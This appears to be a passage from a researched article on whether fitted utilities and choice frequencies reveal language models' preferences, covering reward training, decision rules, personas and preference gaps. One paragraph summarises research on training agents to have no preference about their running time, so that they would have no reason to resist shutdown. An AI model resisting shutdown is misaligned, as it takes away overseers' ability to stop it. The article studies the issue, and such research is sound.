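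Reusens and colleagues also ran ten rounds at a temperature of 0.7 and obtained broadly similar amounts, although Llama's estimates varied widely between rounds. Changing the prompt's wording had a larger effect. The original prompt described the club's breakfast and its evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Removing this description cut willingness to pay for the club by roughly half in all three models. Part of the drop may be reasonable, because the shorter prompt no longer promises breakfast. But the estimates depend too much on the description to represent a fixed value that each model assigns to club access.

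### Different mixes with identical frequencies

Even perfect data may not reveal which rankings a system uses. Suppose one system follows a-b-c-d half the time and b-a-d-c the other half. Another follows a-b-d-c half the time and b-a-c-d the other half. If a menu includes both a and b, each system chooses each of them half the time. If it includes only one of them, both systems always choose that one. Both choose c and d equally often from {c, d}. The two systems therefore have the same choice frequencies on all 11 menus of two or more options.

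The preferences behind them could be very different. Suppose a is a large donation to one political party and b is a large donation to its rival, while c and d are small donations to the same two parties, respectively. The system that mixes a-b-c-d with b-a-d-c is partisan on every occasion, though not always for the same party. The other system always balances the two parties by favouring one with the large donation and the other with the small one. Nobody could tell the two systems apart from their choice frequencies alone.

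In the network of sets from the section on testing, both systems first add c and d, in either order, to form the set {c, d}, and then add a and b in either order. The frequencies determine the total probability of the rankings that take each step, but not whether the rankings that reach {c, d} by adding c after d put a or b on top. With three options, only one option can be added to each set of two, so the frequencies determine the whole distribution.

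A tester who knows that one draw lasts for a whole session could tell the two systems apart by asking about both pairs in the same session. Otherwise, it is safer to report what all the fitting distributions share, such as how often *a* ranks first. Claims about which preferences go together need further evidence.

### What logits measure after reward training

Reading a logit as a utility assumes that a higher score means a more valued option. One common way of training chat models gives a reason for doubt. The training raises a reward, often a score that predicts human approval, and applies a penalty when the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. If $p_i$ is the reference probability of option *i*, $r_i$ its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the training tries to find probabilities $\pi_i$ that maximise

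$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i-\beta\sum_i \pi_i\ln\frac{\pi_i}{p_i}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another can't help, so $r_i-\beta\ln(\pi_i/p_i)$ must be the same for every option. Rearranging gives

$$\pi_i\propto p_i\exp(r_i/\beta)$$

The trained model's probabilities therefore depend on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model is four times as likely to give one answer as another, and the rarer answer earns a reward that is higher by β. Training lowers the odds on the more common answer from 4 to 4/*e*, or about 1.47 to 1. The trained model still gives that answer 60% of the time, although the other earns a higher reward. Lowering the temperature makes the mismatch worse, raising the share to 68% at 0.5 and 100% at zero.

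Tests of fit would not reveal this. If the reference model follows a Luce rule and the rewards don't depend on the menu, the trained model also follows a Luce rule, with weights of 4 and 2.72 in this example. It would therefore satisfy regularity and every Block-Marschak inequality, even though the fitted utilities would rank the two answers in the opposite order from the reward.

A researcher with access to both models can separate the reward's influence from the reference model's by subtracting the reference model's log-odds from the trained model's. Here the difference is 0.39 − 1.39 = −1, which means the rarer answer's reward is higher by one β. This is exact only if training reached the maximum of its objective, and it gives the reward only in units of β, so the reward's absolute scale remains unknown unless β is known.

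The calculation shows that logits needn't measure what the training rewarded, but the part that doesn't come from the reward may still reflect values. A reference model may give the safer portfolio a higher probability because the phrase is common, or because the model was trained on text by writers who valued safety. The reward may also be higher for an answer because of its tone. It would therefore be too quick to call the reward the model's real preference and the rest mere habit.

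### Decision rules

A system may switch between simple rules without valuing the options at all. Seror treats random utility models and random rule models as two versions of the same idea, in which a chooser draws a decision process at random. In a random utility model each process maximises a utility, while in a random rule model each process is a simple rule that may give no answer on some menus.

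Mixtures of rules and random utility models overlap. The rule "take the portfolio with the lowest risk", with a fixed tie-break, is also a fixed ranking, so a constant mix of such rules is a random utility model. The rule "take the first option listed" is not a fixed ranking, because its choice depends on the order in which the options are presented.

Suppose a system uses one of three rules each time it chooses, picking the higher return 50% of the time, the lower risk 30% of the time and the first option listed 20% of the time. In the portfolio question, where B has the higher return and A the lower risk, it chooses B 50% of the time when B is listed second and 70% when B is listed first. Raising B's return from 12% to 13% doesn't change these frequencies, because every rule still selects the same portfolio. Cutting B's risk below A's makes the lower-risk rule select B, so B's frequency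 rises by 30 points. If the system's choices depended on a continuous utility instead, both improvements would make B more likely, by an amount that depends on their size.

Seror estimates how often people use each rule by comparing menus that share the features thought to influence which rule people use, but on which the rules recommend different options. Each menu gives an equation for the same unknown frequencies, and the equations determine them if the menus include enough different patterns of agreement among the rules.

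Buchanan and Foster's results count against the simplest version of this account for one-token answers about portfolios. The log-odds moved smoothly as the portfolio changed step by step, and their utility formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' logit gaps. But a more flexible model, in which the weight on each rule changes gradually with the return, could produce the same pattern. To compare the accounts fairly, a tester has to specify the rules and the features that drive them before seeing the choices.

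### Personas

A language model can also answer as different personas. It might be cautious in some conversations and adventurous in others. If each persona had a fixed ranking of the options, and the probability of adopting each persona were the same for every menu, the model's choices would fit a random utility model exactly. The fitted distribution would then describe the mix of personas.

Telling a model to play a character changes its estimated utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. One model can therefore produce different sets of utilities depending on its instructions, and possibly none of them is its own.

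In the hotel study, Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible. Gemini then chose the cheaper room every time. These choices were perfectly consistent, but the logit model could not be fitted properly because no finite price coefficient can produce a predicted probability of exactly 100%. When the user was instead on a business trip paid for by the company, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK\$92,562, more than a hundred times the original figure. A likely reason is that price hardly affected Gemini's choices any more, so the estimate was calculated by dividing by a price coefficient close to zero.

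These changes came from instructions, and an assistant should spend less for a poor student than for a company. They don't show that a model switches between personas unprompted. A tester could check for that by specifying one character. If unprompted switching caused a 70–30 split, the split should then move most of the way to 100–0.

The persona explanation fits long answers better than short ones. In a one-letter answer, the model computes a single set of logits before the software draws anything, so there is no earlier random step that could select a persona. Any mixture of personas would have to be blended into those logits. In a longer reply, the sampled opening words can commit the model to one persona, and the later choice can follow from it.

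### Gaps in preference

Thornley and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, treat random choice between two options as a sign that an agent lacks a preference between them. They want an agent that has no preference about how long it runs before someone shuts it down, and so would have no reason to resist. They trained simple agents to move around small grids, with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same running time. The agents learned to vary their choices. As in other cases of deliberate randomising, the frequencies came from a reward for variety, and they don't measure how good each running time is.

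Taken literally, this criterion would imply that a language model has no preferences, because softmax sampling at a positive temperature gives every option some probability. A more informative test is to improve one option slightly. An indifferent chooser would then pick the improved option, but a chooser with a preference gap may remain undecided. For example, someone torn between careers in law and music may still be torn if the law salary rises by \$500, although they would certainly take the higher law salary over the lower one.

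The table is for a system that chooses A and B equally often. A+ is a slightly better version of A, and the tester shuffles the order of the options.

| Explanation | A+ over A | A+ over B |
|---|---|---|
| One utility scale, strong response | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| One utility scale, weak response | Just above 50% | Just above 50% |
| Preference gap | Near 100% | Near 50% |
| Mix of personas that disagree about A and B | Near 100% | Near 50% |
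| Always takes the first option listed | 50% | 50% |

Both comparisons are necessary because a tester who compared A+ only with B could mistake a weak response to the improvement for a preference gap. For Llama 3.1 8B, an improvement worth one percentage point of return would raise an even split only to about 51%.

A distribution over rankings fits the frequencies in the preference-gap row if it gives a probability of one half to the ranking A+, A, B and one half to the ranking B, A+, A. A single utility scale with equal noise doesn't fit, because strong stochastic transitivity would require A+ to beat B at least as often as it beats A. But the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues use can come close by giving B a much larger variance than A and A+. Their good fit is therefore compatible with some preference gaps.

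They also propose that when a model always picks "A", whichever outcome has that label, it is expressing indifference between the two outcomes. As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities predict choices much better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the model simply had a position bias, because it would remove much of that bias. Both explanations also predict that order matters most between options of similar value.

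Slightly improving one option could also help here. If the model is indifferent and answers "A" out of habit, it should choose the better option as soon as there is one. If position instead adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the improvement has to exceed that amount before the model favors a better option listed second. With a position component of 1.6, as in the earlier example, and an improvement worth 0.5, the model would still choose the first option about 75% of the time.

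### Why a good fit counts as evidence, and how much

The best argument for taking fitted utilities seriously is that the fit could easily have failed. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and Thurstone's model predicts the choices between them from only two numbers per outcome. Random answers would not produce utilities that predict choices outside the data used to fit them. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, across different labels and question wordings, and when the questions followed long passages of unrelated software code. Economists attribute preferences to people on similar evidence, without examining their brains.

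The models' internal activity also provides some evidence. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a model's choices from its internal activity while it processes each outcome. The probes were more accurate for larger models. Information about which outcome the model will favour is therefore present before it is given the pair of options, which would be surprising if its preference formed only when it had to choose.

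Buchanan and Foster tested their method on models whose preferences they had set, training one version of Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk aversion of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045. On portfolio menus held out of training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The method can evidently recover a risk attitude when a model has one. This doesn't establish that an ordinary model's choices come from the same kind of calculation, since the researchers had trained these two to match the formula.

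A good fit means less if the statistical model could have fitted very different data just as well. Seror checks this by shuffling the choice frequencies between menus, which destroys any real pattern, and fitting the model again. The random rule model could hardly fit the shuffled data. A more flexible benchmark model predicted the original choices slightly better, but it also fitted much of the meaningless variation in the shuffled data, and its accuracy fell sharply on a separate dataset. The same check would be useful for utilities fitted to language models.

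The choice of outcomes also affects the correlation. Mazeika and colleagues' list includes receiving \$10, receiving \$500,000 and a catastrophic asteroid impact, which almost any sensible chooser would rank in the same order. Such large contrasts can produce a high correlation even if the order of similar outcomes changes with the wording. Mazeika and colleagues' comparison with random rankings rules out arbitrary answers, but not this possibility. Wasson and colleagues used moral violations of similar severity and found much less stable choices. Correlations calculated only among outcomes of similar value would be more informative.

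Helzner's fitted model reproduced features of GPT-4o's choices in all 15 checks, but Helzner points out that this doesn't prove it captures the mechanism inside GPT-4o. In simulations with a known answer, the method recovered overall sensitivity well but was less able to separate the two parts of expected utility, the effects of a claim's features and the values of the outcomes. The same choices could therefore reflect different combinations of the two.

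For some purposes the mechanism doesn't matter. A travel company that wants to know which rooms its assistant will book can use the fitted utilities as long as the questions keep the same form. The mechanism matters when the form changes, as it did when a shorter description halved the value of the hotel club. Different mechanisms imply different effects of such a change, and a good fit to the original questions doesn't show which effect to expect.

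A probe shows that a model's internal activity contains information about its choices, but the model may not use that information when it chooses. In a stronger test, researchers could alter the activity that the probe reads so that one outcome appears more valuable, while leaving the prompt unchanged. If the model then chose that outcome more often on every menu, and also favoured it in tasks that don't involve choosing between "A" and "B", the fitted utilities would describe something that helps to produce its behaviour.
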